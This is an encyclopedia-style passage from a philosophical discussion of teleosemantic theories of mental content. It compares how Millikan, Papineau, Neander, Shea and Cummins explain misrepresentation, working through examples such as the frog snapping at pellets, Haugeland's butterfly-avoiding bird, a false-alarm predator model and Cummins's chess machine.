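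Past frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to catch anything, so perhaps R represents these too. One reply on Millikan's behalf is that only conditions specific to R count, and oxygen is present whether or not R occurs. Overly detailed contents are harder to exclude. An infected fly or a nearby crow might have killed the frog, so perhaps R means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of signalling this only if it were sensitive to signs of infection or crows, and it is not. But if most flies are healthy, a small dark shape is a fairly good sign of healthy food as well as of food.

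Paul Pietroski raised a different objection using imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection favours the mutation only for this reason. Millikan's theory therefore implies that the state represents the absence of snorf and that no state of a kimu represents red. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and it would walk up to a red flag in the middle of a pack of them.

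Millikan accepts this consequence. She replies that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, because nutritional value is invisible.

### Papineau: success in achieving an end

Papineau also looks at how a representation is used. In his general scheme, a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a representation R with behaviour B. R represents the condition C that ensures B will achieve E. Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear one of their alarm calls. Looking up helps them survive if an eagle is coming, so the call means "eagle", whatever prompts other monkeys to make it.

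The call would mean this even if it were nearly always false. Suppose that only one call in a hundred signals an eagle, that a needless glance upwards reduces a monkey's fitness by 1 unit, and that failing to look up when an eagle comes reduces it by 500. A monkey that responds to all hundred calls loses 99 units to needless glances but avoids losing 500. Natural selection would favour responding to every call, but the 99 false alarms contribute nothing to this advantage. The call's function is to deal with eagles, and it performs this function only when it is true.

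A false belief can also lead to success by luck. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a dried-up stream, believing it has water, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey's thirst is satisfied, but the belief has not performed its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

For creatures with beliefs and desires, Papineau explains the content of desires first. A desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning has favoured it. A belief's content is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. If a desire for food and one belief lead a person to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. In practice a person acts on many beliefs together, including beliefs about where the fridge is, so the formula has to apply to whole sets of beliefs. Even then, true beliefs do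 not guarantee success, because success also depends on circumstances the person may have no beliefs about.

In the 1990s Papineau doubted that a creature without beliefs and desires had states with determinate content, but his 2016 scheme covers such creatures. To apply it to the frog, we need to know the *specific function* of its prey-catching system, which is the most immediate effect the system is supposed to have. A heart's specific function is to pump, and it has done its job even if the lungs fail to supply oxygen. If the prey-catching system's job is to get food into the stomach, then R means "food" and misrepresented the pellet. If its job is only to get small, dark, moving things into the mouth, catching the pellet was a success.

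### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander, whose main book on the subject is *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looks at the producer. She argues that sensory systems have *response functions*, which are functions of entering a certain state because something in particular has caused them to. On her account, a sensory state R represents C, and not some nearer link in the causal chain, if two conditions hold:

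1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to a nearer link, it did so because responding to the nearer link was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

The second condition addresses the distality problem. A frog responds to an object by responding to the light the object reflects, but it does not respond to the light by responding to the object, so R represents the object rather than the light.

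The object's nutritional value has no effect on the frog's eyes, and natural selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Selection instead favoured frogs for responding to things that were small, dark and moving, because such things were often nutritious. R therefore means "something small, dark and moving", and a frog that snaps at a pellet represents the pellet correctly but fails to feed. By the same reasoning, the kimu's state means "red".

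On Neander's theory, the frog can still make mistakes. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. The theory also allows for errors without damage, as when a contrast illusion makes something look red to a person with healthy eyes.

The emphasis on causes creates problems elsewhere. Some visual cues correlate with distance without being caused by it, and it is hard to see how Neander's theory could allow a state based on such cues to represent distance. Collier argues for a version on which R has the function of varying with C, whether or not C causes R. Thoughts about tomorrow raise a similar difficulty, since tomorrow does not cause them, but Neander intended her account only for sensory states.

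### Shea: exploited relations and stabilised functions

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory does without a strict division between producers and consumers, since many brain systems are too interconnected to divide in that way. He starts with what a system achieves, and looks for internal states that help to explain how. A system represents if:

1. It produces some outcome robustly, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
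2. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own persistence has stabilised this outcome. (Shea also accepts functions that come from a designer.)
3. It produces the outcome by means of internal states that stand in useful relations to the world.

A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet the robustness condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes meets it minimally. The relations in the third condition can be correlations, such as the one between R and prey, or structural correspondences, in which relations among internal states match relations among things in the world. Critics have objected that these requirements are too easy to meet.

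If a frog's way of catching prey is robust enough to qualify, selection has presumably stabilised the outcome of getting fed. R correlates both with food and with small, dark, moving things, but its correlation with food seems to explain more directly why snapping fed past frogs. R's content is therefore probably "food", as on Millikan's theory, which would make R an error when the pellet causes it. The problem of the infected fly may arise here too.

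### Whether the frog has made a mistake

| Version | What fixes the content | The frog's state means | Is the pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What R was recruited to indicate | Unclear for an innate state | Unclear |
| Millikan | What the consumer Normally needs | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau (2016) | What makes the behaviour achieve its end | Probably frog food | Probably |
| Neander | What the producer should respond to | Something small, dark and moving | No |
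| Shea | The relation that explains a stabilised outcome | Probably frog food | Probably |

Another proposal, from Nicholas Agar, combines two of the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food", which also makes the pellet an error. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, argues that Millikan's theory leaves the content indeterminate, and proposes that R represents the cluster of properties that tend to occur together in the frog's prey. That content is roughly "fly", which would make the edible beetle an error as well. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that Millikan narrows the range of possible contents but does not reduce it to one.

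One of these theories may be right, so their disagreement does not show that the content is indeterminate. But Fodor argued that functions could never settle the matter. If flies and small, dark, moving things always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one would have been just as useful as snapping at the other. We could then describe the frog as a detector of either, and whether it was wrong about the pellet would depend on which description we chose. This would bring back the disjunction problem, since the theory was supposed to provide a standard that did not depend on an observer.

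The standard reply is that selection depends on causes as well as correlations. Pumping and thumping always went together in hearts, but only the pumping kept animals alive. Similarly, food kept frogs alive because it was nutritious, not because it was dark.

Neander pointed out that this reply is incomplete, because each effect in a chain can contribute to a trait's selection. In her example, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes increases their uptake of oxygen, which lets them climb to higher ground, where they find richer pasture and so have more young. In the frog, detecting something small, dark and moving and then swallowing something nutritious are links in one such chain. Each theory therefore needs a further principle for choosing a link, and Millikan and Neander choose different links.

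### How to choose, and whether we must

*How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes using the science of vision, rather than intuition, to decide between Neander's and Millikan's accounts. Theories of vision usually hold that the visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents anything deeper, such as whether the object is edible. This favours Neander, because on Millikan's account the frog's visual system seems to represent food without representing what food looks like.

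But a theory based on use need not give every visual state a content about survival. Papineau considers mechanisms that detect edges and pass their outputs to other mechanisms, which use them to build representations of whole objects. The outputs represent edges because the later mechanisms need information about edges. If the frog's brain also works in stages, an early state might represent something small and dark while a later one represents food. We would then need to know which state triggers the snap.

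Another option is to accept that a state can have more than one content. Collier argues that when his version of teleosemantics assigns several contents to a state, they serve different explanatory aims. "Something small, dark and moving" explains why the frog snaps at pellets, while "food" explains why snapping has benefited frogs. But then snapping at a pellet is an error for the purposes of the second explanation but not the first, and there is no further fact about whether the frog was wrong.

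Daniel Dennett and, more recently, Karl Bergman have argued that some indeterminacy in what a frog represents is harmless. Bergman compares it to vagueness and gives reasons to think it does not extend to human beliefs. This seems largely right. On all three contents in the first table, the frog is correct about a fly and wrong about a hand, so there is a standard even if its boundary is vague. But it is indeterminate whether the frog is wrong about the pellet, which was supposed to be the clear case of a healthy animal making a mistake. The frog's remaining undisputed errors come mainly from brain damage or tricks of the light.

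The content of a state would be easier to determine in a more flexible animal. Buckner proposes that a state represents whatever it tends to track better over time as the animal learns by correcting its failed predictions. If a bird pecked at pellets, found them inedible and gradually learned to ignore them, its state would be about food, and its early pecks would have been errors. Buckner agrees that more modest contents seem better suited to animals as inflexible as frogs.

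### From frogs to horses

Natural selection did not give anyone a state whose function is to detect horses in particular. The woman at the fence learned what horses are. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* describes a common objection that teleosemantics cannot account for contents that played no part in our evolution.

Millikan answers that new things can derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them. When an octopus settles on an unfamiliar patch of seabed, its skin may take on a pattern that no octopus has had before. The mechanism that produces the pattern has the function of matching the octopus to its surroundings, so the new pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus there, and it fails if it stands out.

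People may similarly have inherited mechanisms for learning to recognise kinds of animal. When such a mechanism fixes on horses, the state it produces acquires the function of recognising horses, not horses together with cows seen at night, because that grouping is not the sort of kind that made the mechanism useful to our ancestors. The woman's state is therefore wrong about the cow, however often cows trigger it. This explanation depends on much speculation about how we learn. It is much less clear how to extend it to thoughts about democracy or quarks, though no other naturalistic theory of content has managed this either.

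## Whether biological function can separate error from malfunction

If a representation's standard of correctness comes from its function, a false representation looks much like a part that has failed to do its job. But a heart can fail to do its job without being mistaken about anything. In his 1998 essay "Truth and Rule-Following", Haugeland argued that biological norms cannot separate error from malfunction. How well teleosemantics can answer him depends largely on whether the producer or the consumer of a representation determines its content.

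### Haugeland's bird

Haugeland, in a passage Toribio quotes, describes a species of insect-eating bird that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not. The species developed a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow butterflies. Suppose a healthy bird, in good light, turns away from a rare harmless yellow butterfly. Haugeland holds that we have no grounds for saying the bird mistook it for a poisonous one. He says the same about a healthy bird that eats a rare poisonous orange butterfly.

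His reason is that the bird's response can mean only what actually sets it off in normal birds in normal conditions. Yellow butterflies, including harmless ones, set it off, so it means at most "yellow butterfly", and the bird was right. The bird would have been wrong only if its response meant "poisonous butterfly", and Haugeland thinks nothing in the bird's biology could give the response that meaning.

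Haugeland concludes that biology never lets us say that a system is working properly and yet misinforms. His principle doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Suppose a white butterfly looks yellow in the light of a low sun, and a healthy bird avoids it. Haugeland's normal conditions include good light, so the bird's response still means "yellow butterfly", and here it is false. He could reply that a bird in such light is not working properly, but then the eyes of the woman at the fence would also become faulty every evening. The harder question is whether a healthy bird in good light can be wrong about a yellow butterfly.

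### Millikan: a sound part in the wrong conditions

On Millikan's theory, it can. Let R be the state that makes the bird turn away.

1. The consumer of R is the mechanism that turns the bird away, and birds have this mechanism because it kept their ancestors from eating poison.
2. It did so only when the butterfly in question was poisonous, so the presence of a poisonous butterfly is a Normal condition for its success.
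3. R therefore means "there is a poisonous butterfly", which is false of the harmless one.

Haugeland's normal conditions are those in which healthy birds see well, while Millikan's include the poison because it helps explain why turning away was useful.

The bird has made an error without any malfunction. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, attribute to Millikan and the philosopher Justin Garson the view that a malfunctioning part is one whose own make-up prevents it from doing what selection favoured it for, in the environment where that selection took place. The bird's mechanism has no such inability, since the same bird would avoid a poisonous yellow butterfly on the next leaf.

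This definition oddly implies that a polar bear left in the Sahara does not malfunction as it overheats, because its body would work well in the Arctic. Oderberg and colleagues think that the bear clearly does malfunction, in a sense that concerns its welfare. But they also require damage, disease or breakdown, and the bird has none of these, so the bird counts as sound on their definition too.

An error need not even involve a failure of function. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, explains this with an example adapted from Millikan. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on. One day the skin stands out so badly that a passer-by moves the chameleon to a surface its skin matches. The colour-changing mechanism has achieved its end, but by accident. Similarly, suppose a snake is hiding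 beside the harmless yellow butterfly. Turning away saves the bird's life, but R is still false because the butterfly is not poisonous.

The orange butterfly does not trigger R, so R cannot be false of it. If the bird has another state that means "this is edible" and makes it peck, that state is false. Otherwise the bird has only failed to represent a danger, without representing that there is none.

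### Neander: what the bird can see

Neander published the paper "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" in 1995. In her later theory of response functions, she agrees with Haugeland about the yellow butterfly. A bird's eyes respond to the colour and not to the poison, so on this theory R means "yellow butterfly", and the bird is right about the harmless one.

But Neander need not accept his general conclusion, as the table shows.

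| What triggers R | Mechanism | If R means "yellow butterfly" | If R means "poisonous butterfly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless yellow butterfly in good light | Sound | Correct | Error |
| Harmless white butterfly in yellow light | Sound | Error | Error |
| Poisonous white butterfly in yellow light | Sound | Error | Correct, by luck |
| Harmless white butterfly that a damaged eye registers as yellow | Faulty | Error | Error |

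Both theories can separate error from malfunction, because a mechanism that works properly can produce an error whichever content R has. They disagree about the harmless yellow butterfly because Millikan bases R's content on the mechanism that uses R, and Neander bases it on the mechanism that produces R. Haugeland's example therefore counts against teleosemantics only if the producing mechanism determines the content, and even then a healthy bird can make other errors.

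A more sophisticated bird might be wrong about the harmless butterfly even if Neander is right about R. Suppose it once fell ill after eating a yellow butterfly and now expects the harmless one to make it ill too. Its visual state would be correct, but its expectation would be false. Neander's theory would not explain the content of that expectation. According to Egan's *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, the theory covers only low-level cognition that does not involve concepts.

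### Toribio: error without blame

Toribio also thinks that the healthy bird can be wrong. On her account, birds of this species use yellow as a sign of poison when looking for food, and this time the sign was misleading. She thinks Haugeland has overlooked the difference between blameless and culpable error. Biology can account for the bird's error but not for a culpable one like that of Joe the logician.

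Toribio describes the bird's error as a failure at its task, and suggests that the bird might die of hunger. But a bird that misses one butterfly will rarely starve, and on Millikan's theory R is false even if the bird finds a better meal a moment later. This matters for Toribio's larger argument that teleosemantic theories explain the rightness of a state by its effects, whereas the rightness of words explains their effects. Millikan's theory involves both directions of explanation. The past benefits of states like R explain why R means "poisonous butterfly". When R is true in a particular case, its truth then helps to explain why turning away does the bird good. Correctness is not simply success in a task, since the bird that hides from nothing can also happen to avoid a snake.

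Toribio still seems right about blame. R helped the bird's ancestors avoid poison, but it doesn't follow that the bird ought to have looked more carefully. Biology does support a weaker distinction, which Oderberg and colleagues draw, between avoidable and unavoidable mistakes. A broody hen will sit on a golf ball and try to hatch it, and as far as they know, nobody can train hens out of this. A frog that mistimes its leap at an insect can do better next time. The frog's mistake was avoidable, but it was not culpable in the way Joe's was, because the frog did not ignore any reasons.

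Oderberg and colleagues define a mistake as something an organism does that threatens its ability to act effectively in its environment. They distinguish mistakes from malfunctions and from things that happen to an organism, such as being crushed by an avalanche. The hen is healthy, so her mistake is not a malfunction. But a mistake in this sense need not be a misrepresentation. A plant that sends out roots too shallow to feed it also makes a mistake, although few people would say that it has false beliefs about the soil. We therefore still need a theory of content to determine whether the hen takes the ball for an egg.

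Oderberg and colleagues compare their account with that of Matthewson and Griffiths, who in 2017 distinguished four ways in which organisms go wrong:

1. A mechanism breaks down, as when a mutation leaves mice short of the hormone leptin and they eat until they are obese.
2. The organism is in an environment for which selection did not equip it, such as a male glow-worm searching for a mate among city lights.
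3. The environment is of the right kind but has become inhospitable, as for a plant in a poor location.
4. The organism prepares for conditions that do not arise. Some water fleas, for example, are born with protective parts that they do not need because predators have become rare.

Matthewson and Griffiths call the last of these heuristic failure. Organisms have to decide how to develop and when to run away before they have complete information, so even a good way of deciding will sometimes give a bad result.

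### An alarm that is usually false

Suppose an animal has an alarm state that a sudden movement of air can trigger, and the animal flees whenever this state occurs. A predator is present on 5% of occasions. The alarm fires on 95% of those occasions and on 30% of the others. Failing to flee from a predator reduces the animal's fitness by 100 units, and fleeing when there is no predator reduces it by 1. For simplicity, assume that fleeing from a predator always works and doesn't reduce fitness.

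Out of 10,000 occasions, a predator will be present on 500, and the alarm will fire on 475 of those. It will also fire on 2,850 of the 9,500 occasions without a predator. If the alarm means "there is a predator", only 475 of its 3,325 firings, or one in seven, are true.

The animal should flee anyway. When the alarm fires, the average cost of each response is:

- fleeing: 6/7 × 1 ≈ 0.86
- ignoring it: 1/7 × 100 ≈ 14.3

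More generally, if p is the probability of a predator given the alarm, fleeing is better whenever 100p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/101.

Like the eagle call of Papineau's vervet monkeys, this alarm is useful even if most of its signals are false. Selection may even favor a less accurate alarm over a more accurate one. A stricter alarm, for example, might fire on 60% of occasions with a predator and on only 2% of those without one. The table gives the losses from four ways of behaving over the same 10,000 occasions.

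| Behaviour | Predators ignored | Needless flights | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 500 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Always flee | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Flee when the original alarm fires | 25 | 2,850 | 5,350 |
| Flee when the strict alarm fires | 200 | 190 | 20,190 |

About 61% of the strict alarm's firings are true, compared with 14% for the original. If we also count silence as correct when there is no predator, the strict alarm is right on 96% of occasions and the original on 71%. But an animal relying on the strict alarm loses nearly four times as much overall, because the strict alarm misses more predators. The animal also does better with the original alarm than it would by fleeing constantly, so it benefits from the information the alarm carries.

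Cockroaches may have an alarm like this. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga describes how air moving fast enough past the fine hairs at the rear of a cockroach's abdomen makes certain neurons fire, and the cockroach takes evasive action. Artiga thinks the neurons probably fire mostly when no predator is around, although he gives no count.

A false alarm of this kind is not a sign of a fault. The alarm is as sensitive as selection made it, and adjusting it to prevent most false alarms would leave the animal worse off. The calculation shows that the alarm usually fires when there is no predator, but this makes the alarm usually wrong only if it means that a predator is present.

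On Millikan's theory, the alarm means "there is a predator", because fleeing was useful only when a predator was there. Those occasions explain why the alarm exists, so it doesn't mean merely "there may be a predator", which would be true nearly every time.

The alarm's meaning is less clear if the producer fixes its content. Unlike a butterfly's poison, an attacking predator affects the senses, because its body pushes the air. On Neander's theory, the alarm might therefore mean something like "a body is rushing this way", if the mechanism responded to such bodies by responding to the air. A gust of wind would then cause an error in a healthy animal, but a harmless animal running past would not. If the alarm means only "the air is moving fast", even the gust causes no error. So the claim that selection can favour a mechanism that is usually wrong but never faulty depends on the same choice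 of content as the case of Haugeland's bird.

### The kimu at the red flag

The kimu, imaginary animals that Pietroski described in 1992, are a problem for the consumer-based answer to Haugeland. They like the red of the sunrise, so they walk uphill each morning, away from their predators, the snorf. If a kimu walks up to a red flag in a pack of snorf, Millikan's theory implies that the state attracting it is false, because that state means that no snorf are there. The kimu is healthy, so this would be another error without malfunction.

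But it does not seem to be the kimu's error. The kimu sees something red and likes it, and it is right that the thing is red. It might not even recognise a snorf in front of it, so we would more naturally say that the kimu doesn't know about the danger than that it has misjudged the danger.

Carolyn Price defends Millikan's interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that we attribute contents to an animal's states to make sense of its behaviour, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than watching the sun rise. One reply is that many people climb hills to watch the sun rise and need no further reason. Another is that Price's interpretation makes it hard to see why a kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf around a red flag, unless it cannot represent snorf correctly when they are near something red. A third is that cognitive science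 may attribute contents to explain an animal's abilities, rather than to give it good reasons for what it does.

Mendelovici thinks that Millikan's acceptance of this result raises a problem of method. Pietroski assumes that we can find out what a state represents by looking at how it helps to explain behaviour, without first adopting a theory of content. If his example doesn't count as evidence against Millikan's theory, it is hard to see what would.

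Neander's theory implies that the kimu's state means "red", so the kimu at the flag represents it correctly. But the same reasoning makes the bird's state mean "yellow butterfly", so the bird is no longer wrong about the harmless one. A teleosemanticist who wants the bird to be wrong and the kimu to be right needs a relevant difference between them. Poison is a property of the butterfly the bird is looking at, but being free of snorf is likewise a property of the hilltop the kimu is looking at, even though the snorf are elsewhere. Learning might be a better difference, since the bird could find out about the poison by eating a butterfly and surviving, but a kimu could equally find out about snorf by surviving an attack. It seems that anyone who relies on Millikan's principle to say that the bird is wrong must also accept that the kimu is wrong.

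### Errors that are useful every time

In the alarm case, at least one firing in seven was true. Mendelovici argues that a theory of content should also allow for representations that are useful, stable and always false. She calls getting things wrong in the same way all the time *reliable misrepresentation*. A representation R of a property P reliably misrepresents for an organism if:

1. R represents P.
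2. Whenever the organism uses R to attribute P to something, the attribution is false.
3. These attributions reliably occur in the same kind of circumstances.

An earlier version of the second condition required only that most of the attributions be false. Artiga pointed out that the cockroach's alarm could meet this version without causing a problem for teleosemantics, and Mendelovici then changed "most or all" to "all".

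In a *clean case*, the representation also helps its owner, persists across generations and has a robust cause. Her main example is colour experience, which would be a clean case if nothing were really coloured. Ripe tomatoes reliably cause us to experience red, and the experience helps us find them.

Teleosemantics allows an animal to be wrong all its life. Artiga imagines a toad that grows up in a laboratory where the only moving things it sees are nutritious pellets. If the state that triggers its snapping means "fly", the toad is wrong every time it snaps. If flies became extinct, all toads could be wrong in this way for centuries. But if the state kept helping toads catch pellets, selection would eventually favour it for that reason. Its content would then change to fit the pellets, and later toads would represent them correctly.

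Mendelovici concludes that teleosemantics, like other theories that base content on tracking things in the world, cannot allow for clean cases, in which the only thing wrong with a representation is that it is false. On Millikan's theory, a state can be false only when the conditions that made such states useful to the animal's ancestors are missing, and in a clean case they are present. This leaves Haugeland with a weaker complaint, that error requires a departure from those conditions even if it does not require a malfunction.

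She gives two main reasons for allowing such cases, one of them from psychology. Our sense of heaviness helps us tell objects apart and recognise them, but it also leads us to expect that something hard to lift on Earth will be hard to lift on the Moon. Perhaps this is because we represent heaviness as belonging to the object itself, when we are detecting a relation between the object and the Earth. Our experience of heaviness would then be both useful and always false. A teleosemanticist could reply that the experience correctly represents how hard the object is to lift here, and that only the belief about the Moon is wrong. That would explain the same successes and failures, so this reason does not seem decisive.

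Her other reason is that teleosemantics would make it too easy to prove that colours exist:

1. I represent some things as red.
2. I do so in conditions like those in which representing things in this way helped my ancestors.
3. According to teleosemantics, a property that I represent in such conditions is one that things have.
4. So some things are red.

We could learn the first premise by introspection and the second by noticing how useful colour vision is. The argument would then settle an old philosophical dispute without anyone examining a coloured object.

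Artiga agrees that teleosemantics excludes the clean cases, but denies that this is a problem. If a state represents whatever explains its selection, it cannot represent anything else, so pointing this out only restates the theory. He also denies that introspection can establish the first premise, because what our colour experiences represent and what conditions favoured them are hard questions for science. If these experiences had never tracked anything, teleosemantics would imply that they are not representations and so could not be false. Artiga finds neither this view nor the denial of colour attractive.

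He adds that scientists often argue from what we represent to what must have existed. Some researchers doubt that people have an innate fear of spiders because only about 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. Artiga thinks they assume that such a fear could have evolved only if there were enough poisonous spiders. Mendelovici replies that the researchers' argument concerns whether the fear would have been useful, and that a representation can be useful without being accurate.

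She uses a parody to answer the claim that she is only restating the theory. Suppose a theory holds that I imagine something if and only if it is true. Then whatever I imagine will happen. A defender could say that, given the theory, this means only that whatever is true is true, but nobody would find the theory any more believable. She also objects to treating colour experiences as empty. On that view, if nothing were coloured, we would have no representation of colour and so could not even think that nothing is coloured.

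Her most effective reply draws on the disjunction problem. Philosophers rejected simple causal theories for implying that a thought about horses was really about either horses or cows seen at night. They could object only because they already had some idea of what the thought was about. Teleosemanticists relied on the same knowledge to present their own theories as an improvement, so they can't dismiss it when it is evidence that we represent colours, whether or not anything has them.

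This does not show that our colour experiences are always false. A teleosemanticist can argue that they represent a property surfaces do have, such as a way of reflecting light, and that introspection doesn't tell us enough to rule this out. But that would have to be an argument about colour. If Mendelovici is right that a brain might keep track of complicated surfaces more easily by representing simple colours that don't exist, a theory of content should not make this impossible by definition.

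## Error as a mismatch between content and target

If Mendelovici is right, teleosemantics ties a state's content too closely to the conditions in which such states were useful. Robert Cummins had already made the broader complaint that content cannot depend on use at all, because a theory that bases content on use leaves no room for misuse. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) asks what content must be like for error to be possible.

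His main example is a chess machine near the end of a game. A look-ahead subroutine has to represent P2, the position that a certain series of moves would produce. Instead it constructs a table of rows and columns that represents another position, P3. P3 is a stalemate, so the machine rejects the moves.

Here P2 is the target and P3 is the content, and the error is the mismatch between them. Cummins argues that different things must determine the content and the target. If either determined the other, they would always match, and there would be no errors.

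The mismatch is also the same whether the subroutine has a bug or works perfectly but starts from bad information about the board. So on this view, we can say a system is in error without knowing whether anything in it is broken.

### Intenders

Cummins calls a mechanism an *intender* if its function is to represent some particular thing. For example, the visual system might have the function of representing the layout of the animal's surroundings. The target of any representation it produces is the current layout, whatever that actually is. In a chess program, an intender might store tables in a variable called CURRENT_POSITION. The program treats any table stored there as showing the current position, whether or not it does.

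The same representation can be correct in one intender and an error in another. When Pavlov's dog hears the bell, it produces a state that means "food". That state is correct if it comes from a mechanism for representing what the dog should expect next, but it would be an error if it came from a mechanism for representing the current sound.

Cummins also distinguishes error from falsehood. Psychologists have found that people recognise letters more easily in words, or in pronounceable nonsense words, than alone. Suppose a student learns this but remembers only the part about real words, and picks that as the best description of the effect in a multiple-choice exam. Her answer is true, but it is an error because the question called for the more general fact. Error and falsehood also differ when someone who wants to refute a claim begins by supposing that it is true. The target is then a false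 proposition, so representing a true one instead would be an error.

### Forced and unforced errors

Suppose a system uses a scheme of representation R for some domain T, and applies an element r of R to a target t in T. Cummins distinguishes two ways in which this can be an error:

- The error is *forced* if no element of R represents t.
- The error is *unforced* if some element of R represents t, but r does not.

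Someone who has never heard of voles may take one for a mouse. If she cannot represent anything as a vole, she will be wrong whichever species she chooses, so her error is forced. A zoologist who knows about voles might make the same mistake, but hers would be unforced. Both women's eyes and brains could be working normally, and the zoologist's error might be reasonable if the animal ran past at dusk.

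A forced error can be permanent. On a view that Cummins takes from Immanuel Kant, the human visual system can produce only Euclidean images, which obey the geometry taught in school. Physical space is not exactly Euclidean, so all our visual images of it would be slightly wrong, though harmlessly so. Kant did not think they were wrong. This would resemble the reliable misrepresentation that Mendelovici wants a theory of content to allow. Cummins argues that if content depended on correct use, we would have to say that the images were not Euclidean, because people have only ever applied them to non-Euclidean space.

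The distinction also matters to psychology. Followers of Jean Piaget think young children get arithmetic word problems wrong because they cannot yet represent what the problems describe. Their opponents think the children can represent it but make mistakes in processing. Cummins thinks a theory that bases content on use would have to say that the two sides do not really disagree.

### Accuracy and effectiveness

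The chess machine's table either matches the position or it doesn't, but many representations can be partly accurate. Cummins treats accuracy as a matter of degree and distinguishes the size of an error from its seriousness. A very small error about a mushroom can kill someone who eats it. Using weight to represent mass can give large errors, but they don't matter if we only want to know which of two nearby objects has more mass.

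He also distinguishes accuracy from *effectiveness*, which depends on how well a representation serves the system, given the resources needed to produce and use it. A map that leaves out many features may be more effective than a more accurate one that would be unreadable on a single atlas page.

Cummins's example from nature is a field mouse that mistakes crows for hawks. Crows greatly outnumber hawks, and the mouse has to recognise a hawk quickly. A fast system that mistakes many crows for hawks, but never a hawk for a crow, may be more effective than a slower, more accurate one. Cummins adds that "hawk" is still not the more effective representation when the bird overhead is a crow, because the error just wastes the mouse's time and energy.

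The alarm that usually fires when no predator is present involves the same trade-off. Cummins uses this trade-off to argue that accuracy can't consist in effectiveness, because if it did, we could not say that the mouse is better off with the less accurate system.

### The argument against use theories

In *More about Error* and the chapter that follows it, Cummins argues that all the theories of content then taken seriously are *use theories*, which have two steps:

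1. The content of a representation is whatever a system applies it to when it applies it correctly.
2. The system applies it correctly when some further condition holds, which the theory must state without mentioning content.

Cummins accepts the first step as trivial. He objects to the second because he thinks no condition in nature guarantees that a representation is accurate.

Conceptual role theories, for example, base a representation's content on its role in the system's thinking. Suppose a machine that uses tables to represent the board keeps losing at chess. We could say that it misrepresents the board, or that it is playing a slightly different game, "schess", and playing it perfectly. If the way the machine uses its tables determines what they mean, any apparent error is better evidence that we have misinterpreted the tables than that the machine has misrepresented the board.

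Cummins argues that errors come more often from good reasoning with incomplete or misleading information, as Alice's did at the bus stop, than from physical breakdowns or shortages of memory or time. If we defined a use as correct whenever it involved no breakdown or shortage, we would have to count these errors as correct, and we could not distinguish a justified belief from a true one.

Cummins says teleosemantics fits the same pattern because it equates correct uses with those that helped a mechanism survive and spread. He repeats Fodor's objection about flies and small, dark things, and adds two of his own.

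Being correct is neither necessary nor sufficient for a representation to be useful. Light bends at the surface of water, so a trout sees an insect flying above a stream in the wrong place. If the trout's jump already compensates for this, representing the insect's true position would make it miss. A trout may also do well by representing every small black particle as an insect, if enough of them are insects.

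These cases don't seem to refute Millikan. The first assumes that an ordinary trout misrepresents where the insect is, but on Millikan's theory the trout's state represents the position its jump is adapted to reach, which is the insect's true position. In the second, Cummins argues that if tolerating false positives was useful, they were among the uses that explain why the mechanism exists. But as with the vervet monkeys' eagle call, the benefit comes only from the true alarms.

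Cummins's other objection is that teleosemantics gets the order of explanation wrong. A rat's internal map of a maze is useful because its structure matches the maze. If the map were correct because such maps had been useful, its correctness could not explain why they were useful. The reply to Toribio applies here too. Past usefulness explains what the map means, and the map's accuracy explains its success today. But the past successes also need explaining, and they too were due to the match between maps and mazes. Cummins thinks that this match fully explains the successes, and that a history of selection adds nothing to the explanation. This objection is stronger, but it works only if a match in structure can determine content by itself.

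### Content as shared structure

Cummins holds that a representation represents whatever has the same structure, regardless of how anyone uses it. The mathematical term for sameness of structure is *isomorphism*. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, explains it with a music class in which each child comes with one parent and everyone sits in a circle. Let I(x) be the parent of child x, f(x) the child on x's left, and g(y) the parent on y's left. If the parents sit in the same order as the children, then for every child x,

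I(f(x)) = g(I(x)).

The parent of the child on x's left sits to the left of x's own parent, so we could work out who is sitting next to a parent by looking only at the children. Similarly, a map can guide a rat by standing in for the maze.

Cummins accepts that a representation equally represents everything that shares its structure. A street map of one town would also represent any other town with the same layout. He thinks this is harmless because the target determines which town the map has to match on a given occasion.

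Isomorphisms are too easy to find. Suppose we pair each child in the class with a different adult at random. Shea shows that we can still define a relation among the adults that matches "on the left of" among the children. We start with any adult, go to the paired child, then to the child on the left, and then to the adult paired with that second child. In symbols, g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y))), where I⁻¹ takes us from an adult to the paired child. This relation may interest no one, but mathematically it is as good as any other. So unless we restrict which relations count, any two sets with the same number of members are isomorphic.

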